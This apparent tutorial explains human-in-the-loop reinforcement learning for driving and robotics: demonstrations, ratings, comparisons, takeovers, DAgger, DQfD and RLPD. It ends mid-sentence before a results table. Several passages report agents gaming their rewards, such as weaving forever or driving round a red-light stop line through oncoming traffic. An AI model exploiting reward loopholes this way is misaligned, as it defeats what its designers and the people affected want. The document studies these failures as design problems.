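# Integrating human judgement into the training of reinforcement learning agents

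## How an agent learns by trial and where a person can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a number after each one. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been right, so it has to work out over many attempts which way of acting earns the highest total. Researchers have used this method to train agents that play board games and video games, control robots and drive simulated cars. A person watching a robot or car train often knows something that the numbers don't reflect, for instance that the car is about to hit the barrier or that it drives in a way no passenger would tolerate. Human input is a way to give the agent that knowledge while it is still learning.

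*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) calls all reinforcement learning a human-in-the-loop method, since someone has to define the problem, decide what the agent can observe and do, and write the reward. People can also step in while the agent is learning, by judging its behaviour, advising it on actions or demonstrating the task. The same idea is used to train language models such as ChatGPT, but the methods described here are for control tasks such as driving and robot manipulation.

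### A car on a road

An agent might, for example, learn to drive a simulated car to the end of a road without crashing. At each step, the agent reads the *state*, which consists of the car's position, heading, speed and distance from the edges of the road. It then picks an *action*, here a steering angle and a pedal setting. The simulator moves the car and returns a new state and a *reward*. In this example, the reward is 1 for every step in which the car is moving, with an extra 5 for the step that reaches the end, and −20 for a crash, which ends the attempt.

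Such a set-up is formally called a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that still matters. A still photograph of the road would be an inadequate state because it doesn't show speed.

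The *policy*, usually a neural network and written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Its purpose is to collect a high *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a crash ten steps ahead contributes about −7 to the current return instead of −20. A lower $\gamma$ makes the driver more short-sighted. Because both the traffic and the policy may involve chance, the agent aims for the highest average return.

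Most of the later methods work on the *Q-value*, or value for short. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. It therefore includes the later consequences of an action, which the reward for a single step leaves out. For example, steering towards the verge may earn the usual reward of 1 for that step and still have a very low value, because it leads to a crash two steps later.

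### Learning from single steps

Nobody hands the agent its Q-values, so it has to estimate them. It could wait until each attempt is over and add up the rewards. The *temporal-difference update* is quicker. It corrects an estimate after one step, using the estimate for the next state in place of the rewards that have not arrived yet:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

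Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the policy picks there, and $\alpha$ is a small number that scales the correction.

If the car is half a metre from the right edge, it might steer slightly left, an action with an estimated value of 4. This earns a reward of 1 and brings the car closer to the middle of its lane, where the policy would go straight ahead, an action with an estimated value of 7. The new evidence for the value of steering left is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3. This is 3.3 above the old estimate, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate rises by 0.33 to 4.33. If the car had steered right and crashed, there would have been no next state, and the evidence would have been just the reward of −20.

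Only the last action before a crash gets that −20 directly. The estimate for the previous action changes once the last action's estimate has dropped, and so on back along the road, which is one reason learning takes so many steps.

A table could hold the estimates if there were only a few states, but a car's position and speed vary continuously, so most of the methods in later sections use two networks. The *critic* takes in a state and an action and outputs an estimated Q-value. Training reduces the error in the square brackets over many recorded steps. The *actor* is the policy, and training shifts its output in each state towards actions to which the critic gives a higher value. A separate actor is useful because steering angles are continuous, so no program can list them all and pick the best. However, the critic's errors also affect the actor. If the critic overrates a sharp left turn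 that nobody has tried, the actor will shift towards sharp left turns.

The program stores each recorded step in a *replay buffer* as an entry of the form (state, action, reward, next state). It repeatedly draws random batches from the buffer, so one step of driving can be used in many updates. This reuse matters a lot on physical robots, where every step takes real time. *OHP-RL* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, describes earlier work that combined human corrections with this kind of reuse, making many updates for each piece of data.

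Most entries in the buffer come from older versions of the actor, which acted differently from the current one. Learning from them is called *off-policy* because the actions in the data need not come from the policy being improved. An on-policy method learns from what the current policy has just done and then discards the data. Off-policy learning works because the Q-value is defined for an arbitrary first action. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the basic concepts, says this action "may not have come from the policy", although all later actions must.

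A person can therefore choose the action instead. Suppose that, half a metre from the edge, the actor would have gone straight on, but a human driver grabbed the wheel and steered left. The buffer entry and the arithmetic are the same as before, so the value of steering left rises from 4 to 4.33. If that now exceeds the value of going straight, the actor's next updates shift it towards steering left, so the person's action changes the policy even though the program never tries to copy the person.

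There are two conditions. First, the action $a'$ in the update must be the one the *agent* would take next. If the program used the person's next action, the critic would estimate how well things go when the person keeps driving, which is too optimistic for an agent that will soon drive alone. Second, the data must be varied. For the table version, the standard proof that off-policy updates of this type reach the correct values assumes that every action continues to be tried in every state. A careful human driver provides many examples of good steering but almost none of what bad steering leads to.

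### Where trial and error alone runs into trouble

Learning by trial can take more steps than people expect. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two simulated driving policies on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu, with the policy being trained controlling all the moving cars. One policy went through 57 years' worth of driving and the other through 630. Each run took eight to ten days on a single processor because the simulator reduces traffic to simple shapes and runs thousands of scenes at once, which can't be done with a real car or robot arm.

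Exploration is the second difficulty. To discover better actions, the agent has to try some that it does not currently favour. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that its agents at first behaved randomly and crashed often. Exploration remains risky later in training. An agent that makes ten decisions a second and picks one in twenty at random takes a random action every two seconds on average, and a single one near the edge of the road can cause a crash. A crash in a simulator only requires a restart, but a crash on physical hardware can destroy it. The critic can learn that a crash is worth −20 only if the agent sometimes crashes.

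The third problem is that the reward may fail to express what people want. More simulation does not solve this, and it probably does not solve the disagreement behind it either. The example car's reward has this flaw, although it looks harmless. If the car is five steps from the end, driving on and finishing gives a return of about 7.4, while weaving back and forth forever, at 1 per step, gives 10. With no time limit, the best policy under this reward is never to arrive. A bonus for finishing of more than 9 would close the loophole, but somebody would have to notice it first. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes a similar real case, in which an agent in a boat race earned more by hitting targets along the track than by heading for the finish.

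Even a carefully designed reward can be exploited. Sisask and colleagues wrote a reward with eight terms, including ones for collisions, red lights, comfort and lane position. They then manually reviewed 110 red-light violations by one of their policies. About 84 per cent occurred because the training and test simulators defined running a red light differently. In the rest, the car was exploiting the reward. The penalty applied to crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane leading into the junction, so the car drove around it through the oncoming lane, which anyone watching would have objected to at once.

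Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on driving by reinforcement learning and found flaws in nearly all the reward functions. Thirteen of the 19 rewarded rules of thumb about how to drive instead of the outcomes people care about. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Designing these rewards is hard partly because a single number has to combine so many concerns, including progress, safety, the law, fuel, comfort and other road users. Passengers and cyclists may well also disagree about how much each person's interests should count.

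Given a fast simulator and a detailed reward, an agent can apparently learn to drive carefully by trial and error without a person intervening in its training. Gigaflow, the system that Sisask and colleagues set out to reproduce, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. The case for human input is strongest where steps are slow or dangerous, or where people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can write it down.

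### Four kinds of human input

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi sort methods by the part of the agent that a person's input changes: the reward, the policy, the exploration or the value function. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, start instead from what the person intends, and separate instructing the agent from evaluating it. Four kinds of input recur in control tasks: demonstrations and takeovers, which instruct the agent, and ratings and comparisons, which evaluate it.

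A *demonstration* is a stretch of the task that a person performs from the start while the program records the states and actions. Demonstrations change the data by adding examples of success. A few human drives put complete, crash-free trips into the buffer before the agent could have managed one by luck. The agent can also copy the recorded actions directly, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. However, good drivers seldom record how to get out of trouble. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) makes this point about recovering from a position near the road's edge. The resulting mismatch between the recorded states and those the agent reaches by itself is called distribution shift.

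A *rating*, also called evaluative feedback, is a score that a person gives the agent's behaviour while it acts. The simplest way to use a rating is to add it to the reward. If a person gives the weaving car −2 at every step, the reward per step falls from 1 to −1, the return from weaving for ever falls from 10 to −10, and finishing the road becomes the better choice. But a person who presses "bad" may be judging where the manoeuvre is heading, not only the last tenth of a second. The rating is then closer to a judgement of value, and the program should use it to correct the critic. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe several such interpretations and report that successful learning depends heavily on choosing the one that matches what people actually do.

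In a *comparison*, which papers call a preference, a person watches two recorded clips of behaviour and chooses the better one. This also changes the reward, but indirectly. The program fits a reward function that gives the chosen clips a higher total than the rejected ones, and the agent then trains on that function. Suppose one clip shows a car waiting at a red light and the other shows a car going round the light through the oncoming lane. The person picks the first, without having to drive or give either clip a score. After enough choices like this, the learned reward for the detour should drop.

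In a *takeover*, also called an intervention or correction, a person seizes the controls during training and acts in the agent's place. The person's action is executed instead of the agent's, so a car that was heading for a crash avoids it and goes on to different states. The person's steps also go into the buffer, adding data from the kind of state that demonstrations tend to miss. Some methods also treat the takeover as a negative judgement of what the agent was doing just before, and lower the value of the agent's action while raising that of the person's.

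## Choosing what to ask people for

The first step in training an agent with human input is to choose the kind of input, because this determines who must be present, what they must be able to do and which training methods can be used. The best choice depends mainly on whether a person can perform the task or only judge it, whether a usable reward exists, whether exploration is dangerous, how fast the task runs and how many hours people can spare.

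### What the task allows

Some tasks are impossible for a person to demonstrate. A six-legged robot with three motors in each leg needs 18 torques set many times a second, far more than anyone can control by hand. But most people can watch two clips and tell which gait is better. Zhang and colleagues compare such a person to a sports coach, who can improve athletes without matching their performance. Sometimes only one person can judge, such as the wearer of a powered leg exoskeleton, who alone knows which gait is comfortable. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes learning users' preferred exoskeleton gaits from their comparisons and ratings.

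Whether the reward is correct matters just as much. Demonstrations can supply the missing successes when the agent almost never earns a correct reward, but they don't help if the reward is wrong. A hundred perfect human drives would not stop the example car from weaving, since the critic would still learn from the same reward. Fixing a wrong reward calls for ratings or comparisons, which change the reward itself.

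Takeovers can prevent a mistake that could wreck the robot, whereas a rating comes after the action and a comparison perhaps hours later. But the person has to see the danger in time. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in a second, so a driver who needs a second to react can't prevent a collision 20 metres ahead.

A simulator can also run too fast for people to rate the driving or take over the car during training. Both training runs by Sisask and colleagues, for example, accumulated driving experience more than 2,000 times faster than real time. People can still record demonstrations beforehand and compare clips that the program has saved.

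Bıyık notes that specialising a large pretrained robot model usually takes hundreds of demonstrations per task. Three hundred one-minute demonstrations take five hours, not counting failed attempts and resets. Comparisons are easier to give, but each one provides little information, so people may have to make many of them. Guarding a robot also requires continuous attention, whereas someone comparing clips can stop and come back the next day.

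### What speaks for each kind, and when it fails

A demonstration contains a lot of information per attempt, and the demonstrator isn't needed during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the drawbacks. Many different rewards fit the same recorded behaviour, so the program often can't determine which one the person had in mind. Methods that infer a reward from demonstrations also have difficulty outperforming the demonstrator. Finally, people's demonstrations often differ from what they would want a machine to do. For example, a driver may take a bend at a speed they would hate as a passenger.

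A person only has to watch an agent to rate it, and the agent can become better at the task than the people who rate it. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that learned an Atari game from ratings and came to play better than their trainers. But ratings can be inconsistent because a score has no fixed reference point. A person's 6 out of 10 may mean something different after an hour of watching the agent improve.

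When people compare two clips, each serves as a reference point for the other, and nobody has to be present while the agent acts. But the answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, and the clips have to be comparable. It is hard to say whether one car drove better on an empty motorway than another did at a crowded junction. Because each answer carries so little information, the learned reward can also favour an accidental feature of the chosen clips, a risk that Kaufmann and colleagues discuss. Choosing the questions well greatly reduces the number of answers needed. Bıyık reports that always asking the question with the highest expected information improved data efficiency tenfold over earlier methods.

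Takeovers produce data exactly where the agent goes wrong, but they need someone who can both watch and perform the task, often from an awkward starting position. Their meaning is also uncertain, because nobody sees how the agent's own attempt would have ended, and the person's action may not be ideal. A driver who swerves to miss a barrier, for example, isn't showing how the car should normally be driven. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) therefore assumes only that the corrected behaviour is better than what the robot had planned.

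Published classifications divide human input finely. Kaufmann and colleagues use six attributes: how many pieces of behaviour a person judges at once, whether the person watches, acts or shares control, how long each piece is, whether the judgement concerns the behaviour itself or some feature of it, whether the feedback is deliberate, and what the person intends by it. Zhang and colleagues cover ratings, comparisons, high-level goals, demonstrations without recorded actions, and records of where a person looks. New forms of input keep appearing, as in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), where a person can move nearby objects instead of pushing the robot.

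### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put these inputs on one scale. They treat each one as a choice from a set of options, made by a person who tends to pick options with a higher reward. If $r$ is a candidate for the reward the person has in mind, the probability of choosing option $c$ from the set $\mathcal{C}$ is

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

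Here $\psi(c)$ is the behaviour that option $c$ stands for, $r(\psi(c))$ is the total reward of that behaviour, and $\beta$ is how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and at a very high $\beta$ they almost always pick the best option. This is the Boltzmann, or noisy-choice, model. Jeon and colleagues show that it is the distribution with the fewest extra assumptions for someone whose choices fall short of the best by a given average amount.

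Each kind of input is a choice from a different set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two clips. In a demonstration, they are all the paths the person could have taken. When a person pushes a robot arm off its course, the options are all the possible pushes, and the program bends the planned path smoothly to fit each one. With an emergency stop, the options are the planned path and one on which the robot stays where it is. A "bad" rating counts as choosing the behaviour the person expected over what the agent did, because experiments have found that people judge relative to their expectations.

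Once the program has these probabilities, it can update its belief about the reward by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old probability of each candidate by $P(c \mid r)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist with a gap of half a metre. The program considers two candidate rewards equally likely, and they score the possible gaps as follows:

| Gap | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.5 m | 2.0 m |
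|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reward | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Brisk reward | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

First, a person compares a clip of the 0.5-metre pass with one of a 1.5-metre pass and picks the wider one. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of this answer is $e^3/(e^0+e^3) = 0.95$ under the cautious reward and $e^1/(e^0+e^1) = 0.73$ under the brisk one. The probability that the cautious reward is correct rises only from 50 to 57 per cent, because both rewards score the wider pass higher.

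Suppose instead that the person takes the wheel and widens the gap to 1.5 metres, with all four gaps available. The probability of this correction is 0.64 under the cautious reward and 0.11 under the brisk one, so the belief in the cautious reward rises from 50 to 85 per cent. The correction is more informative because the person passed over the 1.0-metre gap, which the brisk reward favours. A comparison between 1.0 and 1.5 metres would have raised the belief slightly more, to 88 per cent. A well-chosen comparison can therefore be more informative than a correction, though a badly chosen one provides almost no information.

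*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that comparisons can narrow down the possible rewards further than demonstrations or corrections can, because they can relate any two stretches of behaviour, including ones that start in different states. This result concerns what comparisons could reveal in total, and it gives little indication of how much a person reveals per answer.

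### Whether people choose like this

The obvious objection is that real people are not noisy optimisers. The model allows only for random mistakes that become rarer the more reward they lose. If someone always brakes too late, the program would count each repetition as further evidence that late braking is good, so more data would make it more confident in the wrong reward. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong model of the person could lead to a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. Bıyık's group has also tried models from behavioural economics that include human biases.

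The assumed set of options may also be wrong. If the person turned the wheel in a hurry and happened to leave a gap of 1.5 metres, they never really considered the other gaps. The correction then shows only that 1.5 metres is better than 0.5, and the belief should be 57 per cent, not 85. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) also points out that the options for a demonstration may be infinite, which makes the sum in the formula hard to compute. It proposes treating inputs as rankings instead.

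Training can still work when people depart from the model. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the behaviour of simulated robots and often gave different ratings to attempts with similar returns. Agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. A later section covers measured human errors and ways to allow for them.

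### Experiments that compare the kinds

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of input: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for whole groups of similar situations (called descriptions), and comparisons between such groups. They tested these in ten simulated environments (six locomotion tasks, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks). A simulated person supplied 10,000 clips' worth of each kind, with up to 50 steps per clip, or 10,000 groups for the two kinds that used groups. The researchers fitted a reward to each kind and then trained an agent on that reward alone.

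Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice in this field, across the environments tested. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best on a swimming task. On a humanoid walking task, the reward learned from demonstrations correlated poorly with the true reward but still produced an agent almost as good as the expert.

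However, equal numbers of inputs can require different amounts of human effort. At ten steps a second, 10,000 demonstrated clips would take about 14 hours of continuous expert control. It is also unclear how a person would score 10,000 groups of joint positions, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) used amounts of feedback closer to what people could provide. On three small grid worlds, the simulated person gave 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 emergency stops or a single demonstration. On the other three tasks, which were swinging up a two-link pendulum, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, it gave 4 to 32 demonstrations or 64 to 256 of each other type of feedback. In the scores below, 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward.

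| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| Pole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

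No single kind of input is best on every task. Demonstrations are far ahead on the lander but far behind comparisons on the grid with a trap. The combination never falls below 93.5, partly because it uses more data. When Baur and colleagues held the total number of inputs fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind on the last three tasks, but on the grids one informative kind often did better than a combination.

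The scores for stops are surprisingly high, given that Kaufmann and colleagues consider emergency stops too uninformative to use alone. They are probably high because the simulated person timed each stop by how far the agent had fallen short of perfect play, which a real supervisor could not calculate.

How the program combines the inputs also matters. Metz and colleagues learned a separate reward from each kind of input and averaged the rewards. This matched the best single kind on one running task but did no better than the average kind on a walking task. Baur and colleagues fitted one reward to all the inputs together, using a separate probability formula for each kind. On the lander, averaging scored 59.9 and the joint method scored 93.5.

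Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when the program trusts people too much. On the grid with sparse reward, overestimating the demonstrator's reliability cut the score from 95.0 to 9.9 when the program learned from demonstrations alone. The same mistake with comparisons alone cut the score from 80.0 to 20.0. With all four inputs, the score stayed at 90 when the program overestimated the reliability of comparisons but fell to 50 when it overestimated that of demonstrations. Combining inputs therefore gives only limited protection against a poor demonstrator.

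If people can provide both demonstrations and comparisons, it probably makes sense to start with demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues tested this on eight grid worlds with simulated answers, averaging over 50 different true rewards. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward quickly and then stopped helping, while comparisons were slower but eventually more precise. Choosing the more informative kind in each round gave both speed and precision.

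The table below gives a starting point for common situations.

| Situation | Ask for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| People can do the task, and the reward is right but rarely earned | Demonstrations | The agent reaches states that no demonstrator visited |
| People can do the task, but the reward is missing or wrong | Demonstrations, then comparisons | The program trusts the demonstrator too much |
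| People can only judge, and clips start from similar situations | Comparisons | Each answer contributes little |
| People can only judge, and clips are hard to compare | Ratings | Standards drift over time |
| Mistakes are dangerous but slow enough to prevent | Takeovers | Someone has to watch all the time |
| The simulator runs much faster than real time | Demonstrations beforehand, comparisons of saved clips | People see only a tiny share of the behaviour |

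## Starting the agent from demonstrations

There are two main ways to use recorded demonstrations, and many systems use both. The program can train the policy to copy the recorded actions, or it can add the recorded steps to the replay buffer and use reinforcement learning to estimate their value.

### Copying recorded actions

*Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning of a policy that copies recorded human actions. The program compares the policy's action in each recorded state with the person's action and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. For continuous actions such as steering angles, the usual loss is the mean squared error over the $N$ recorded steps:

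$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the person's action in state $s_i$, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. If the person steered 4 degrees left and the policy outputs 1 degree left, that step adds 9 to the sum. When there are only a few possible actions, the policy outputs a probability for each, and the loss is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(a_i|s_i)$. Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, used this version to train a network on about two hours of human play in a racing game where the possible actions were left, right and no action.

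*ReNeg and Backseat Driver* (Beck, Littman and Papakipos, 2019) derives the squared error by assuming that people's actions follow a bell curve around one best action. This assumption fails if half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, because the average of their actions would steer the car into the obstacle.

Cloning needs no reward, and the agent doesn't have to act while it learns. Zhang and colleagues describe a drone that learned to fly along a forest trail from images recorded by cameras on a hiker. Each image was labelled with the hiker's walking direction.

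### Why small errors grow

A low loss shows only that the policy copies well in states that the demonstrator visited. Suppose a driver always stays within 20 centimetres of the lane's centre. If the cloned policy steers slightly wrong and ends up 40 centimetres off, it has no examples to copy there, so its next action is likely to be worse and may take it further out. The build-up of mistakes from this distribution shift is called *compounding error*.

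Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Their result covers a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 when the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states the *demonstrator* visits. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the demonstrator's, then

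$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

$T$ is squared because there are $T$ chances to make a mistake and each can spoil all the remaining steps. With a 1 per cent error rate over 100 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.01 = 100. That is the highest cost possible in 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The worst case can occur. An average error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps could mean that the policy is always wrong on the first step and right on all the others. If that first mistake puts the car in a ditch, the car is off the road for all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly and the car still can't recover from any of them, it has a 63 per cent chance of going off the road and is off it for about 37 of the 100 steps on average.

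Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a better bound for a policy that has a low error rate in the states it reaches *by itself*:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

The error rate $\epsilon$ is now measured in the policy's own states, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator acts from then on. If a good driver can always recover from a mistake at an extra cost of at most 1, the same error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps adds at most 1 to the total cost. With $u = 5$, it adds at most 5. But on a road along a cliff, $u$ can be close to 100, and the advantage over the first bound disappears. An error rate of 1 per cent is also harder to achieve in the policy's own states, since ordinary demonstrations contain few of them.

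*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a 2024 result that, with discrete actions, changing the loss can be enough to avoid a penalty for longer tasks. With continuous actions such as steering angles, however, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system being controlled is stable. The same paper finds that demonstrations which cover the surrounding states well prevent this. For instance, a driver could drift towards the verge on purpose and record the recovery, as long as the program doesn't also copy the drifting.

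Another remedy is action chunking, in which the policy outputs several actions and carries them out before it reads the state again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains the usual argument for this, which is that it leaves fewer decisions at which errors can compound. With chunks of ten actions, the policy makes only ten decisions in 100 steps, but the car can't react to a pedestrian who appears in the middle of a chunk.

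### DAgger

Ross and colleagues also proposed a way to get a low error rate in the policy's own states. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. A person demonstrates the task, and the program clones a first policy.
2. The policy performs the task while the program records the states it reaches.
3. The person labels each of these states with the action they would have taken.
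4. The program adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the program keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the program can also take the person's action on a random share of the steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never reach. DAgger's guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ and a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. The loss of a neural network generally isn't strongly convex, so the support for using DAgger with neural networks comes from experiments.

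Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. A person supplied about 1,000 steering labels per lap. Ordinary cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all very similar. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In a Super Mario game, where a planning program stood in for the person, cloning often left the character stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its data contained no examples of getting unstuck.

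Step 3 is hard for people. A driver normally steers a little, sees what the car does and adjusts, but a person labelling the policy's driving can't do this because their steering has no effect on the car. Beck and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to know the right steering angle. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012), which used DAgger on a real drone, reports that the pilot's labels also came late, because the pilot had to react to whatever the drone did. The researchers let the pilot label a recording played back at a third of its speed, which made the labels more accurate but delayed the correction until after the flight.

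Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* that the person also cannot prevent a crash while the policy is in control. *HG-DAgger* (2018) therefore lets the person take over the controls, as a later section explains. If labels are likely to be poor, plain demonstrations may be the better choice. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) suggests that plain demonstrations can match DAgger-style labelling when the model is a deep network and there is enough data.

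### Demonstrations inside reinforcement learning

The cloning loss doesn't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. A two-degree steering error counts the same on an empty road as beside a cyclist. A cloned policy also has no way to improve on the demonstrator, even with DAgger. Reinforcement learning can address both problems if there is a usable reward.

An agent can start from a policy cloned from demonstrations and then continue with reinforcement learning. The weak point of this approach is the critic, which has to estimate the values of actions that no demonstrator tried. Temporal-difference updates then spread any overestimate to earlier states.

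Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, dealt with this in a method called DQfD. They used Atari games with up to 18 possible actions, so the agent could simply choose the action with the highest Q-value and needed no separate actor. Before the agent played at all, the program made 750,000 updates on human demonstrations. These combined the ordinary one-step update with a ten-step version, which carries rewards back faster, a penalty on large network weights, and a *margin loss*:

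$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action. The margin $\ell$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other action. Suppose the demonstrator steered left, and the network gives left a value of 4, straight on 3.5 and right 1. With the margin added, these become 4, 4.3 and 1.8, so the loss is 4.3 − 4 = 0.3. The loss reaches zero once the value of left is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action. It therefore lowers the value estimates for actions the demonstrator didn't try, while the temporal-difference updates keep the values consistent with the rewards.

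When the agent starts to play, its own steps join the demonstrations in the replay buffer. New steps eventually overwrite the agent's old ones but never the demonstrations, and the margin loss applies only to the demonstrations. DQfD samples from the buffer using *prioritised replay*, which draws a step more often if the network's estimate for it was far off. A step's chance of selection is proportional to $(|\delta| + b)^{0.4}$, where $\delta$ is the last error in its estimate and $b$ is 1 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the agent's own steps. If both have an error of 0.1, a demonstrated step is drawn about 2.6 times as often as one of the agent's. If both have an error of 5, it is drawn only about 8 per cent more often.

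Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 games, each of which a person had played 3 to 12 times. In 41 of the games, DQfD did better over the first million steps than the same type of agent without demonstrations, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. Pure cloning did worse than the person in every game, but DQfD beat the person's best attempt in 14.

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method, RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), which doesn't pre-train on the demonstrations or add a loss term for copying them. It draws half of every batch from the demonstrations and half from the agent's own steps. With 2,200 demonstrated steps and 200,000 of the agent's own, a batch of 256 would contain 128 demonstrated steps, compared with about three under uniform sampling.

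RLPD limits overestimated values by adding *layer normalisation* to the critic. This rescales the signals inside the network to a fixed size, so the critic can't output an arbitrarily high value for an untried action. The method also trains ten critics instead of the usual two and can make many updates per step. On three tasks with a simulated robot hand, RLPD beat the best earlier results even when Ball and colleagues gave it only 22 human demonstrations. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of the three tasks.

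RLPD can also use mediocre demonstrations, because it learns from the recorded rewards and doesn't assume that the recorded actions were good. But it needs a reward for every recorded step. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training physical robots, uses RLPD as its core method. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises the random choice within each half because it ignores how useful a step is to the current policy, and selects steps actively instead.

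### Cloned driving with a safety reward

The largest test of the combination in driving is *Imitation Is Not Enough* by Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), most of them at the self-driving company Waymo. They used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their method, BC-SAC, trains the actor to choose actions that the critic values highly and to give the recorded human actions a high probability. The reward covers only safety, becoming negative when the car is less than a metre from another vehicle or the road's edge, so the copying term has to produce normal driving.

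In the simulator, the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. Lu and colleagues compared BC-SAC with behaviour cloning, with reinforcement learning alone (SAC), and with MGAIL, which trains the policy as it drives in the simulator to produce states and actions like those of human drivers. A segment counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. The table shows failure rates in per cent for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the data, averaged over three runs. Progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver's.

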